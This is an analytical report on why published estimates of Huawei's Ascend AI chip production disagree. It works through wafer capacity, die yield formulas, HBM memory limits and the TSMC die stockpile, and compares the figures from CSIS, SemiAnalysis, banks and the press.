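# Why published estimates of China's AI chip output disagree

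## How an estimate of AI chip output is built

AI chips are processors for the heavy arithmetic of training and running AI models. China's leading designer of them is Huawei, the telecommunications and electronics company, which sells them under the name Ascend. Huawei doesn't publish how many it makes, so governments, banks and research firms estimate the number, and their estimates differ widely. In June 2025, US Commerce Department official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 Ascend chips that year, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025). Three months later, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) at SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, put the figure for the same year at 805,000 in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*.

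An outsider can convert a factory's wafer count into a chip count with one short calculation. Much of the disagreement comes from the numbers that analysts put into the calculation. Some comes from how they define a chip, and what they count as making one, before they calculate anything.

### Who makes the parts

A finished AI chip is a package of several pieces of silicon. The logic dies do the arithmetic. A die is a rectangular piece cut from a wafer, the thin disc on which a factory builds circuits. Beside the logic dies is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which holds data and feeds it to them. Memory makers build HBM by stacking memory dies, and the industry counts it in stacks. The logic dies and HBM sit on an interposer, another slice of silicon with dense copper wiring. Joining these parts into one device is called packaging. The research group Epoch AI explains in a 2026 study of Huawei's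 production that the short connections inside the package carry far more data than wiring on a circuit board could.

Huawei designs the logic die, and Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's leading contract chipmaker, fabricates it. CXMT, the country's largest memory maker, is only beginning to produce high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in volume. Foreign suppliers have covered the shortfall. According to CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made the first Ascend 910 in 2019, but US rules cut Huawei off in 2020. Huawei later obtained more than two million more Ascend dies from TSMC through intermediaries, which analysts call the TSMC stockpile or the die bank. It also stockpiled Korean HBM before US controls on memory took effect in December 2024.

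Lithography machines use light to print circuit patterns onto a wafer. The newest kind, extreme ultraviolet (EUV), can print very fine layers in one pass, but export controls have kept EUV machines out of China. SMIC uses older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, whose longer wavelength cannot print such layers in one pass. It therefore splits a fine layer into several coarser patterns and prints them one after another, a technique called multipatterning. Each extra pass takes machine time, so a given set of tools finishes fewer wafers. Each pass also adds another chance of misalignment or contamination, which lowers the yield, the share of dies that work well enough to use.

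SMIC's output also depends on tools other than lithography machines. Industry sources told Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, that SMIC had enough DUV machines at the end of 2024 but was short of American tools for etching, deposition and inspection (*DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*). The shortage of inspection tools also made it harder to raise the yield. A forecast that counts only lithography machines can therefore overstate what SMIC can make.

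### From wafers to working dies

The calculation begins with wafer starts per month, the number of 300 mm wafers that a factory begins to process each month. The analyst totals these over a year, then multiplies by the allocation, the share of advanced wafers that goes to AI chips. SMIC's advanced lines work at 7 nm, an industry label for a generation of manufacturing technology, and make both Huawei's phone processors and its AI chips. CSET described Huawei as having to choose between the two. Allen adds that laptops, telecommunications equipment and SMIC's other customers also compete for these wafers. Outsiders can only guess at the allocation, and doubling it doubles the estimated number of dies.

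Next comes the number of dies that fit on a wafer. Dividing the wafer's area by the die's area gives too many, since rectangles do not fill a circle and the dies at the rim come out incomplete. A common approximation, which *SIAM* (2021), a paper on multi-die AI hardware, uses for its cost estimates, subtracts a term for the rim:

dies per wafer = πd²/4S − πd/√(2S)

Here d is the diameter of the wafer and S is the area of the die. The first term is the wafer's area divided by the die's area. The second is the wafer's circumference divided by the diagonal of a square die, which approximates the number of dies lost at the edge. Allen gives the Ascend 910B die an area of 665.61 mm². On a 300 mm wafer, the first term is 106.2 and the second is 25.8, so nearly a quarter of the silicon is lost at the edge, before counting defects. That leaves about 80 dies, which matches Allen's figure.

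The formula ignores the die's exact proportions, the lanes needed for the saw, and the unusable ring at the wafer's edge. For the main die of the first Ascend 910, which measures 31.25 by 14.6 mm, CSET calculated 120 dies per wafer after allowing for saw lanes and a 3 mm edge margin. The formula gives 124, an error of about 3 percent, which is much smaller than the uncertainty about yield.

Defects fall roughly at random on a wafer, so a large die is more likely to contain one than a small die. Lecturers at WPI, an engineering university in Massachusetts, illustrate this with a wafer that yields 6 good dies out of 13 (46 percent) when cut into large dies and 60 out of 68 (88 percent) when cut into small ones. The defects ruin about the same number of dies in both cases, but each large die takes up a bigger share of the wafer.

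The simplest yield formula treats defects as independent of one another and counts a die as good only if it catches none:

Y = exp(−S × D)

D is the defect density, usually measured in defects per square centimetre. Epoch AI gives the example of Huawei's Kirin 9020 phone processor, which has a die of 137 mm². If 70 percent of these dies work, D is about 0.26, and 12 percent of 800 mm² dies from the same production line would work. The larger die has 5.8 times the area, so its yield is 0.70 to the power of 5.8.

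Larger dies also reduce output in two ways, because fewer fit on a wafer and a smaller share of them work. At the same defect density, a wafer of 910B dies would have a yield of about 18 percent and give 14 good dies. The Ascend 950, Huawei's chip for 2026, uses dies of about 400 mm². The formulas give 143 of those per wafer, a yield of 35 percent and about 50 good dies. Both the 950 and the 910C of 2025 need two logic dies per chip, so a wafer would supply 25 chips instead of 7 without any improvement in SMIC's process. Epoch AI thinks Huawei probably shrank the die for this reason. A 2026 forecast that used the old die size would be too low by a factor of more than three.

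*Wafer-scale Computing* (2023), a survey of very large chips, gives a defect density of 0.09 per square centimetre for TSMC's 7 nm process, and a yield of around 60 percent on a 510 mm² die. Allen's sources put SMIC's yield on the 910B die at 20 percent. Under the simple formula, that yield implies a defect density of about 0.24 per square centimetre, between two and three times TSMC's.

Real defects tend to cluster, so several may fall on the same die, and more of the other dies survive. *Lifecycle Cost-Effectiveness Modeling for Redundancy-Enhanced Multi-Chiplet Architectures* (2026) gives this as the reason for preferring the negative binomial formula. *Chiplet Actuary* (2022), a cost model for multi-die chips, writes it as Y = (1 + DS/c)^(−c), where a smaller c means stronger clustering. The choice of formula matters when the yield of AI dies is inferred from that of phone chips. With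 c set to 2 as an illustration, and the same starting yield of 70 percent at 137 mm², the 800 mm² die yields 22 percent instead of 12.

Two analysts could correctly report different yields for the same wafer if they define a working die differently. Both formulas deal with defects, but a die with a defect may still be worth selling. CSET found that Huawei's 910B models run with 20 to 25 active AI cores, the repeated blocks that do the arithmetic, compared with 30 to 32 in the first 910. One explanation CSET offers is that the 910B die also has 32 cores, but SMIC's yields were too low for Huawei to switch them all on. Allen's 20 percent covers only fully functional dies, and an unknown further share works with degraded performance.

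### From dies to finished chips

To the good dies from the factory the analyst adds any that the company already holds:

good dies = wafers per year × allocation × dies per wafer × yield + stockpiled dies

Dies are useless without memory, so the next step compares two supplies and takes the smaller:

finished chips = packaging yield × the smaller of (good dies ÷ dies per chip) and (HBM stacks ÷ stacks per chip)

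Most versions of the 910B carry one logic die and four HBM stacks, while the 910C carries two dies and eight stacks. The supply that runs out first, dies or stacks, limits the year's output.

Packaging yield is the share of finished chips that still work after the dies and memory have been joined. Industry sources told Allen that it was roughly 75 percent for the 910C. The package has ten main parts, so even a success rate of just over 97 percent for each would produce that result. A failure at this stage is expensive because it can waste good dies and scarce memory. According to *Chiplet Actuary*, multiplying the yields of successive stages works for a single-die chip but does not describe the more complex assembly of a multi-die one. A single figure for packaging yield is therefore a simplification, though most estimates have to use one.

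A worked example for the 910C shows how the inputs interact. It uses Allen's figures for yield, packaging and SMIC's 7 nm production in early 2025 (20,000 wafers a month). The figures for allocation, the stockpile and memory supply are invented.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wafers for AI chips | 20,000 × 12 × 50% | 120,000 |
| Dies on those wafers | 120,000 × 80 | 9.6 million |
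| Good dies | 9.6 million × 20% | 1.92 million |
| With stockpiled dies | 1.92 million + 0.5 million | 2.42 million |
| Chips the dies allow | 2.42 million ÷ 2 | 1.21 million |
| Chips the memory allows | 8 million stacks ÷ 8 | 1 million |
| Finished chips | 1 million × 75% | 750,000 |

Memory limits output in this case. If SMIC raised its yield from 20 to 30 percent, it would make nearly a million more good dies, but Huawei would finish no more chips than before. If Huawei instead obtained twice as much HBM, output would rise only to about 908,000 chips, because it would then run out of dies. Two analysts can disagree sharply about SMIC and still publish the same total if both think memory is the limit.

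The estimate also depends on which chip Huawei makes. With the same dies, memory and packaging yield, it could finish 1.5 million of the smaller 910Bs. The memory term has to change for the Ascend 950PR, which, according to Epoch AI, probably uses a slower, more plentiful kind of memory instead of HBM.

### What the published figures count

Even with every input settled, two estimates might not be comparable, because "chip" can mean a die or a finished package. The House Select Committee on China (2025), in a letter to the Commerce Secretary, used "chips" for the nearly three million dies that TSMC had produced for a Huawei shell company. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* counted 2.9 million of these dies and estimated that they would make 800,000 910Bs and 1.05 million 910Cs, or 1.85 million finished chips before any losses in packaging. Had Huawei put every die into 910Cs, which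 use two each, the total would have been 1.45 million.

Capacity, production and shipments also get mixed up. Capacity is what factories could make, production is what they do make, and shipments are what leaves for customers, perhaps after months in a warehouse. *Huawei's Advanced AI Chip Capacity Assessed at Only 200,000/Year* quotes Kessler's assessment that "production capacity for 2025 will be at or below 200,000". Patel and colleagues, in a single sentence, call their series both Huawei's production and units shipped. Their number includes chips with TSMC dies, which Kessler's may leave out, since a statement about capacity could easily refer only to what Chinese factories can fabricate. That would narrow the gap between the two estimates but not close it, because Patel and colleagues expected SMIC alone to make enough dies in 2025 for about a million 910Cs and almost half a million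 910Bs. They could still hold that Huawei had dies for far more chips than it would ship, because many of those dies would have to wait for memory.

An estimate for Huawei covers only part of China's output, because Cambricon, Biren, Baidu and Alibaba design AI chips too. Huawei's rivals compete with it for domestic HBM, and Cambricon also uses SMIC's wafers. Treating the national supply of a part as Huawei's can therefore overstate Huawei's output. Patel and colleagues calculated that China had procured 13 million HBM stacks, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs at eight stacks each. That figure assumes that Huawei gets every stack and that every package works. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei got 80 percent of the stacks and that 80 percent of packages survive. On those assumptions, the same 13 million stacks make about 1 million 910Cs.

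The least visible difference between estimates is how they handle timing. Epoch AI allows five months from the start of a wafer to a finished chip, so wafers started after July become chips the following year. This lag hardly matters for a factory running at a constant rate, but it matters a lot for one that is expanding. If a factory has been starting 10,000 wafers a month and climbs steadily to 30,000 over one year, multiplying the December rate by twelve gives 360,000 wafers. The factory actually starts 240,000 that year, and only about 161,000 emerge as chips by the end of it. Analysts often have only a year-end capacity figure, so the largest of the three numbers is the easiest to produce. Epoch AI treated the forecasts for CXMT's HBM wafers as year-end rates and applied the five-month lag, which together cut its estimate of Huawei's 2026 output from domestic HBM by a factor of four.

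## CSIS, March 2025: a low yield and a large foreign stockpile

Gregory Allen's March 2025 report for CSIS is mainly about the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. It does not forecast how many chips Huawei would make that year, but it gives figures for almost every input such a forecast needs. Most of these figures come from unnamed officials and industry sources. The figures cover two supplies of logic dies, a finite stock that TSMC had already made and SMIC's production, which was about to grow.

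### The stock from TSMC

Government officials told CSIS that TSMC had made more than 2 million Ascend 910B dies for Huawei's shell companies and that Huawei now had all of them. An unnamed Taiwanese official had also acknowledged to the *New York Times* that the chips "ended up in the hands of Huawei". Allen estimated that the dies were enough for 1 million 910Cs, which use two each. His packaging yield of 75 percent would reduce that to 750,000, a calculation he did not make, but the lower figure appeared in Wccftech's *China's Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions*.

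The 750,000 figure covers the whole stockpile, regardless of when Huawei uses the dies, and excludes everything SMIC makes. It is therefore not directly comparable to forecasts for 2025, such as SemiAnalysis's 805,000. Huawei had probably used part of the stockpile before Allen wrote, since Patel and colleagues think it supplied Ascend production in 2024 as well as 2025.

The figure of 2 million dies could be too low or too high. It is a minimum, and SemiAnalysis later counted 2.9 million, enough for nearly 1.1 million 910Cs at the same packaging yield. But the officials spoke of dies that TSMC had manufactured, and Allen treated all of them as usable. Epoch AI describes Huawei's purchase as roughly $500 million of wafers, and some dies on a wafer are always defective. *Wafer-scale Computing* gives a defect density of 0.09 per square centimetre for TSMC's 7 nm process, at which about 55 percent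 of 910B dies would work. Allen does not specify whether the officials counted every die on the wafers or only the good ones. If they counted every die, the stock held about 1.1 million good ones, enough for only 410,000 finished 910Cs.

A million 910Cs would also need 8 million stacks of HBM. Allen thought Huawei probably had enough, partly because it had about four months to buy between August 2024, when Bloomberg reported the US plan to restrict memory sales, and December, when the controls took effect. Industry sources told CSIS that Huawei had stockpiled at least a year's supply, mostly from Samsung and possibly through shell companies. That year's supply is based on Huawei's own production plans, which Allen does not give, so nobody can convert it into stacks. Patel and colleagues later counted 13 million stacks, which supports Allen's judgement because they would cover the whole TSMC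 stock if Huawei received most of them.

### What SMIC could add

SMIC made all its 7 nm chips at SN2, a factory in Shanghai. By Allen's figures for wafers and yield, SN2 would supply 320,000 good dies a month if it made only Ascend dies, enough for 120,000 finished 910Cs. At that rate, SMIC would need a little over six months to match the number of 910Cs that could be made from the TSMC stock. In practice it would need much longer, because Ascend got only a share of the wafers.

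Sources told CSIS that SMIC was aiming for 50,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, which required American tools that it lacked. Two other Chinese chipmakers, SiEn and Pensun, had bought such tools legally after telling the suppliers that they would make only less advanced chips. Some of the machines had never run. According to Allen's sources, SMIC negotiated a transfer of tools from these companies and from a Huawei factory in Dongguan in late 2024 and completed it in the first quarter of 2025. SMIC was then limited by floor space, since its earlier public statements implied a capacity of about 42,500 wafers a month at SN2. To reach 50,000, it would have to either fit in more equipment than planned or also make 7 nm chips at the neighbouring SN1 factory. Allen did not know which it would do.

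Allen also calculated what SMIC would produce if 50,000 wafers a month all went to Ascend. It would make 4 million dies a month, of which 800,000 would work fully, enough for 400,000 910Cs before packaging losses. That is 4.8 million 910Cs a year, or 3.6 million after packaging losses. Allen called this allocation unlikely, and memory would have ruled it out anyway, because 4.8 million 910Cs need 38 million HBM stacks, about three times the later count of China's entire foreign stock. The calculation is useful mainly as an upper limit on dies. It also shows that a low yield alone cannot justify a low estimate of Huawei's output, since SMIC could make this many working dies at a yield of only 20 percent.

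### Where the yield figures come from

The 20 percent figure is older than Allen's report. The Korean business daily Chosun Biz reported it for the 910B in mid-2024. According to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly facing bad AI chip yields*, machine translations of the Chosun Biz report disagreed on whether four out of five processors were defective, and therefore useless, or only contained defects, in which case many could still be sold with some cores switched off. Tom's Hardware guessed that 20 percent of the chips were perfect and that Huawei could sell many of the others as slower models, since making them would hardly be profitable otherwise.

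In November 2024 Reuters reported a 20 percent yield for the 910C. Trivium China's *Huawei plans to push Ascend 910C into mass production in 2025* (2024) repeats this figure and adds that the 910B reportedly had a 50 percent yield. The difference is puzzling because a 910C is two 910B dies in one package. If Huawei joined dies without testing them, both dies would work in 25 percent of packages, and Allen's packaging losses would lower the yield to about 19 percent. But chipmakers normally test dies first to avoid wasting good ones. It seems more likely that the 50 percent figure included dies good enough for a cheaper 910B and the 20 percent figure did not, although neither report confirms this.

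The *Financial Times* published the best-known higher figure on 24 February 2025. Two people with knowledge of the matter told the newspaper that Huawei had raised the yield of its latest AI chips to close to 40 percent, from 20 percent about a year earlier. The newspaper defined yield as the percentage of "functional chips", as quoted in Wccftech's *Huawei Ascend 910C chip reportedly achieves yield rates equal to NVIDIA H100*. Tsai and Li, in *Huawei Ascend 910C reportedly hits 40% yield, turns profitable*, identify the chip as the 910C and the process as N+2, SMIC's second-generation 7 nm technology. They add that the Ascend line had become profitable for the first time and that Huawei was aiming for a 60 percent yield.

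Industry sources told CSIS that the newspaper was wrong and that the yield was still 20 percent. The two reports appeared weeks apart and concern the same process, so improvement over time can't explain the difference. Allen suggested that the newspaper's sources might have counted dies with reduced performance as well as fully functional ones.

Mizuho, a Japanese bank, put the yield at about 30 percent in May 2025, in a sentence that also forecast more than 700,000 Ascend units for the year. Saleem's *Mizuho* quotes the sentence from an analyst's note about Nvidia. The figure is for SMIC's yields in general, with no process specified and no method given. TechNode's *Huawei to ship 700,000 Ascend AI chips in 2025 despite yield challenges* (2025) repeats it as the yield of the 910C. Zafar's *Morgan Stanley Guts SMIC's Huawei AI GPU Revenue By More Than 50%* reports that Morgan Stanley also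 used 30 percent, for the 910B in 2025, and expected 70 percent by 2027. Morgan Stanley counted 78 dies per wafer, almost the same as Allen, so their estimates of good dies per wafer differ almost entirely because of the yield.

Phone chip yields offer a rough check on these figures. Allen's sources said that 50 to 70 percent of SMIC's processors for Huawei's Mate phones worked. TSMC's 7 nm process had shown a similar gap between small and large dies, with more than 90 percent of Apple's A12 phone chips working at roughly the time when only 41.5 percent of Nvidia's much larger GPU dies were free of defects. If the Mate processor was about the size of the Kirin 9020, 137 mm², the simple yield formula implies a yield of 3 to 18 percent for the 910B die. The formula for clustered defects, with the same illustrative clustering as before, gives 11 to 26 percent. Allen's 20 percent fits these ranges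 reasonably well. If 40 percent of 910B dies were flawless, 80 percent or more of the phone chips should have worked. This counts somewhat against reading the *Financial Times* figure as a share of flawless dies, although both of Allen's numbers come from unnamed sources and might both be wrong.

### Selling dies with defects

A chipmaker can disable a defective core on an AI die and sell the die as a slower model, a practice called binning. According to CSIS, Nvidia builds electrical fuses into its chips and blows some of them after manufacture to disable faulty or redundant parts.

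Binning can account for the whole gap between 20 and 40 percent. Under the simple formula, a 20 percent yield means an average of 1.6 defects per die. About 32 percent of the dies, or 26 of the 80 on a wafer, would then have exactly one defect. Suppose that in 16 of those 26, the defect lies in a core that Huawei can switch off. The wafer then holds 16 flawless dies and 16 slightly weaker ones, and someone who counts every functional die will correctly report a 40 percent yield. Profitability would also depend on the 40 percent figure, because Huawei earns money on every die it can sell.

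Allen thought that buyers had little interest in weakened Ascend chips, unlike weakened Nvidia ones. If so, some of the extra dies would work but not sell. But Huawei sets the 910B's specification. If the die has 32 cores, as CSET thought possible, and the official specification requires only 25, a die with seven defective cores still meets it. Allen counts dies as fully functional if their defects do not affect performance, so even his 20 percent may include some dies of this kind.

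An estimate of output has to use a yield that matches the product being counted. Starting from 40 percent and adding an allowance for binned dies probably counts those dies twice, while starting from 20 percent and adding nothing may leave out chips that Huawei sells.

Binning also helps explain the highest yield figures. At TSMC's defect density, only about 55 percent of 910B dies would be flawless, or 59 percent if defects cluster. Huawei's target of 60 percent and Morgan Stanley's 70 percent are both higher, even though SMIC lacks the EUV machines that TSMC used for its best 7 nm yields. Unless SMIC is about to surpass TSMC's 7 nm yields, these figures must include dies with some cores switched off.

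Later calculations also use yields of 35 and 65 percent. The 35 percent yield lies between the banks' figure and the newspaper's. It also matches the simple formula's result for the smaller die of the Ascend 950, so its meaning depends on the die. The support for 65 percent is thin. It falls within the range in Wccftech's *SMIC 5nm yields between 60 and 70 percent, claims tipster*, but that rumour concerned a different process, and another leaker's source in China said it was made up. A 65 percent yield for the 910B die makes sense only as a hope for later years or as a generous count of binned dies.

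The number of wafers required depends heavily on the assumed yield. The table below assumes 80 dies per wafer, two dies per 910C and a 75 percent packaging yield. The last column shows how many SMIC wafers would match the 750,000 chips from the TSMC stock.

| Die yield | Origin | Good dies per wafer | Finished 910Cs per wafer | Wafers for 750,000 910Cs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | CSIS, March 2025 | 16 | 6 | 125,000 |
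| 30% | Mizuho and Morgan Stanley, 2025 | 24 | 9 | 83,000 |
| 35% | Later calculations | 28 | 10.5 | 71,000 |
| 40% | *Financial Times*, February 2025 | 32 | 12 | 62,500 |
| 55% | TSMC's defect density, for comparison | 44 | 16.5 | 45,500 |
| 65% | Later calculations | 52 | 19.5 | 38,500 |

Raising the yield from 20 to 40 percent increases the good dies on each wafer from 16 to 32. At SMIC's early 2025 rate of 20,000 wafers a month, matching the TSMC stock would take 52 percent of a year's wafers at the lower yield and 26 percent at the higher one. An analyst unsure of both yield and allocation can therefore reach the same output estimate by doubling one and halving the other.

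### Yields since then

Allen expected SMIC's yield to rise well above 20 percent, because the transferred equipment would ease its shortage of inspection tools and because engineers learn faster when they process more wafers. There is little public evidence that it did. Patel and colleagues still called SMIC's yields poor in September 2025. Around the end of that year, Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026* again put the yield at about 20 percent, this time for AI chips from Huawei's rival Cambricon. This is another strict count, because the article treats a die as a failure if it misses its frequency or voltage targets, even when Cambricon could sell it as a lesser product. Huawei's dies have a different design and may have done better.

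Meanwhile SMIC had introduced N+3, its third-generation 7 nm process. *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (Ahmad and Wagner, 2026) reports that its finest metal lines have a spacing of 32.5 nm, about 10 percent tighter than in Intel's newest processors. SMIC achieves this through aggressive multipatterning. The teardown firm TechInsights found the process in Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone chip. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's latest mobile is China's most advanced process node to date* quotes TechInsights analyst Rajesh Krishnamurthy, who expected "significant yield challenges". In March 2026, TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* concluded that N+3 was good enough for phones but would not be viable for data-centre chips, whose much larger dies would have low yields.

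Yet Epoch AI reports that Huawei makes the Ascend 950 on N+3 and had one version in mass production in the first quarter of 2026. The smaller die may make this possible. By May, TechInsights itself was arguing in *The $100 Billion Question* (2026) that smaller dies and advanced packaging would give Chinese AI chipmakers reasonable yields.

Neither TechInsights piece estimates the yield. TrendForce's *Cambricon Remains China's Top AI Chip Startup* (2025) estimates around 20 percent for N+3 and its planned successor N+4, and rates N+2 as more stable, with a better yield. It does not specify which die the 20 percent applies to, and the implied yield of the Ascend 950 depends heavily on this. If 20 percent of 137 mm² phone chips work, the simple formula implies that less than 1 percent of 400 mm² Ascend 950 dies do, or about one per wafer, and Huawei could hardly mass-produce the chip. If the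 20 percent applies to the 950 die itself, a wafer gives 29 good dies. If it applies to a die as large as the 910B, the 950's yield would be 38 percent and a wafer would give 54.

The last two readings are the plausible ones. They imply 14 to 27 Ascend 950s per wafer before packaging, compared with eight 910Cs at Allen's 20 percent yield. Huawei would therefore get considerably more chips from each wafer in 2026 than in early 2025 even if the headline yield did not improve, although the extra patterning on N+3 probably means SMIC can process fewer wafers with the same machines.

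## SemiAnalysis, September 2025: enough dies, too little memory

Six months after Allen's report, Patel and colleagues agreed with him that SMIC's yields were poor, but concluded that Huawei would soon have more working dies than it could use because it was running out of HBM. They estimated that Huawei had shipped 507,000 Ascends in 2024, mostly 910Bs, and would ship 805,000 in 2025, including 653,000 910Cs. They expected output to fall to between 250,000 and 300,000 in 2026 unless Huawei found more foreign memory.

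SemiAnalysis gives the number of TSMC dies, SMIC's total advanced capacity and the supply of memory in the text of its article. Its assumptions about SMIC's yield and allocation appear only in charts. The text describes the yields only as conservative and lower than those of TSMC and other foreign companies. A further section, on Nvidia's future in China, is for paying subscribers. Outsiders can therefore rebuild the memory forecast from published numbers, but can test the die forecast only by trying combinations of yield and allocation.

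### What two years of shipments used up

Each 910B uses one die and four HBM stacks, and each 910C uses two dies and eight stacks, so shipments can be converted into parts. The table below counts every 2024 chip as a 910B and then adjusts for Allen's packaging yield of 75 percent.

| | Chips | Logic dies | HBM stacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, all as 910Bs | 507,000 | 0.51 million | 2.03 million |
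| 2025, 910Bs | 152,000 | 0.15 million | 0.61 million |
| 2025, 910Cs | 653,000 | 1.31 million | 5.22 million |
| Total | 1,312,000 | 1.97 million | 7.86 million |
| Total with packaging losses | | 2.62 million | 10.5 million |
| Foreign stockpile | | 2.9 million | 13 million |

The totals are minimums, because some of the 2024 chips were 910Cs. If nearly half were 910Cs, the two years' chips used 2.96 million dies and 11.8 million memory stacks.

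On these figures, the TSMC stock could have supplied almost every Ascend that Huawei shipped in two years. The 805,000 figure is therefore weak evidence of SMIC's output, because Huawei could have reached it with very few dies from SMIC. This is true only if nearly all of the 2.9 million TSMC dies worked. If 55 percent worked, as TSMC's defect density implies for a die of this size, Huawei had 1.6 million working dies and needed at least another million from SMIC.

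### The dies that came through Sophgo

SemiAnalysis had reported in April 2025 that the stock came from about $500 million of 7 nm wafers that Huawei bought through another Chinese company, Sophgo. Every 910B and 910C that the US government, TechInsights and others had acquired by then contained TSMC dies. In an interview, ChinaTalk's *Dylan Breaks Huawei and Tariffs Right*, SemiAnalysis's founder, Dylan Patel, put the purchases at over $500 million in 2024 alone, but called the figure an allegation that he had not been able to validate.

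The number of dies has broader support. The House Select Committee's count was almost the same, and 3DTested's *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs* reports that the analyst Lennart Heim arrived at about 3 million.

It is unclear whether these counts include defective dies, but the price of a wafer could answer this. If 2.9 million is every die on the wafers, at 80 per wafer, Sophgo bought about 36,000 wafers for $13,800 each. If it counts only working dies, and 55 percent of all dies worked, Sophgo bought about 66,000 for $7,600 each.

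Patel and colleagues expected the stock of TSMC dies to run out within nine months, by about June 2026. That forecast implies that Huawei was already mixing in dies from SMIC. Huawei was using about 160,000 dies a month in 2025, including those lost in packaging. If all the dies it used since the start of 2024 had come from TSMC, the stock left in September 2025 would have lasted roughly four to six months.

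SemiAnalysis also reported a rumour, which it could not verify, that TSMC was still supplying Huawei through a different company. By September, Patel and colleagues believed that Huawei was using shell companies to have TSMC make its data-centre processors and the switches for its large computing systems. These orders would not add any Ascend dies, but they would leave more of SMIC's wafers free for Ascend.

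### How many advanced wafers SMIC can process

Patel and colleagues estimated that SMIC's capacity at 7 nm and below would be 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and called the estimate conservative. Other published figures differ by more than a factor of two. The Japanese newspaper Nikkei reported in February 2026 that China was making fewer than 20,000 such wafers a month and wanted to reach 100,000 within one or two years, according to TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *China to increase leading-edge chip output by 5x in two years* cites that report alongside SemiAnalysis's estimate and a note from the Swiss bank UBS.

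| Origin | Wafers per month | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| CSIS, March 2025 | 20,000 in early 2025; SMIC's goal of 50,000 by the end of the year | SMIC, 7 nm |
| SemiAnalysis, April 2025 | Nearly 50,000 in 2025 | SMIC, advanced processes |
| Patel and colleagues, September 2025 | 45,000 at the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026, 80,000 in 2027 | SMIC, 7 nm and below |
| Nikkei, February 2026 | Fewer than 20,000; goal of 100,000 within one or two years | China, 7 nm and possibly 5 nm |
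| UBS, early 2026 | 30,000–50,000 in 2025, 50,000–60,000 or more in 2026; goal of 150,000–160,000 by the end of 2027 | Several "advanced" factories in China |

The UBS figures probably measure the capacity that factories add each year, so they may not support SemiAnalysis as they appear to. Tom's Hardware took them as China's total capacity at 28 nm and below, in which case SMIC's 7 nm lines would account for only part of it. But UBS wrote "combined capacity expansion", which could also mean annual additions, and that reading fits the 2027 goal of 150,000 better. If the factories added 30,000 to 50,000 in 2025 and 50,000 to 60,000 in 2026, they could reach the goal by adding at a similar pace in 2027. If the figures are totals, the factories would have to add at least 90,000 in 2027 alone.

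Nikkei's number is harder to reconcile with SemiAnalysis's. Nikkei's sources may have meant the wafers SMIC processed, while Patel and colleagues may have meant the wafers its equipment could process. SMIC's co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, told investors that the company had bought some key machines early, without the supporting equipment, and that these machines might not form production lines in 2026. He was not speaking specifically about 7 nm, but Allen's sources had described the same problem at that node a year earlier.

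The *Financial Times* reported in August 2025 that SMIC planned to double its 7 nm capacity the following year, according to TrendForce (2025). Doubling 45,000 would give 90,000, far above what Patel and colleagues expected for 2026, while doubling 20,000 to 30,000 would give 40,000 to 60,000. Patel and colleagues' figure for the end of 2025 is therefore best treated as an upper estimate of the wafers SMIC was actually finishing.

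China's total output may be larger than SMIC's. The same *Financial Times* report described a factory dedicated to Huawei's AI chips that would open by the end of 2025, with two more to follow. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* reports that the three together could produce more than SMIC's comparable lines do now. Patel and colleagues believed Huawei owned and ran such factories, and left them out of their SMIC figures. Hua Hong, China's second-largest contract chipmaker, may add several thousand 7 nm wafers a month by the end of 2026, according to heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production*.

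### Whether the dies add up

Patel and colleagues wrote that at most 20,000 wafers a month would be enough to produce "millions of Ascend die per month". This cannot be right for the 910B die, because 20,000 wafers with 80 dies each would produce only 1.6 million dies even if none were defective. At a 20 percent yield, 20,000 wafers a month would produce 3.8 million good dies a year. 3DTested gives the claim as several million chips a year, which is presumably what Patel and colleagues meant.

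SemiAnalysis similarly claimed that allocating less than 10 percent of SMIC's capacity could produce more than a million dies as soon as early 2026. This is again possible if the dies are counted over a year. Nine percent of 45,000 wafers a month holds 3.9 million dies a year, and a million of them would work at a 26 percent yield.

The quarterly forecasts, which 3DTested attributes to SemiAnalysis without showing the calculation, are less consistent. SMIC was forecast to make 1.2 million Ascend dies in the last quarter of 2025. This is feasible, since at a capacity of 45,000 wafers a month and a 40 percent yield, it would take 28 percent of the wafers. The forecast for the last quarter of 2026 was more than 5 million dies, with half of SMIC's output going to Ascend and a yield below 50 percent. Half of 60,000 wafers a month comes to 7.2 million dies a quarter before yield losses, so 5 million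 good dies would require a yield of 69 percent. Either Ascend gets more than half of SMIC's wafers, or the yield is much higher than 3DTested reported.

For the whole of 2025, Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to make dies for 1 million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs, which comes to about 2.5 million. The share of wafers that this takes depends on whose capacity figure is correct:

| SMIC wafers per month | Share needed at 20% yield | Share needed at 40% yield |
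|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 65% | 33% |
| 45,000 | 29% | 14% |

SemiAnalysis also wrote that SMIC gave Ascend a relatively low percentage of its capacity, because small phone processors were better business while yields were poor. That fits the lower row, but 45,000 was the SemiAnalysis figure for December, and SMIC had fewer lines running for most of the year. Zafar reports that Morgan Stanley estimated AI production at 7,000 wafers a month in 2025, rising to at most 18,000 by 2027. At the 2025 rate, SMIC would have made about 2.7 million good dies that year with a 40 percent yield, or about 1.3 million with a 20 percent yield. So 2.5 million is possible only with a yield close to the *Financial Times* figure.

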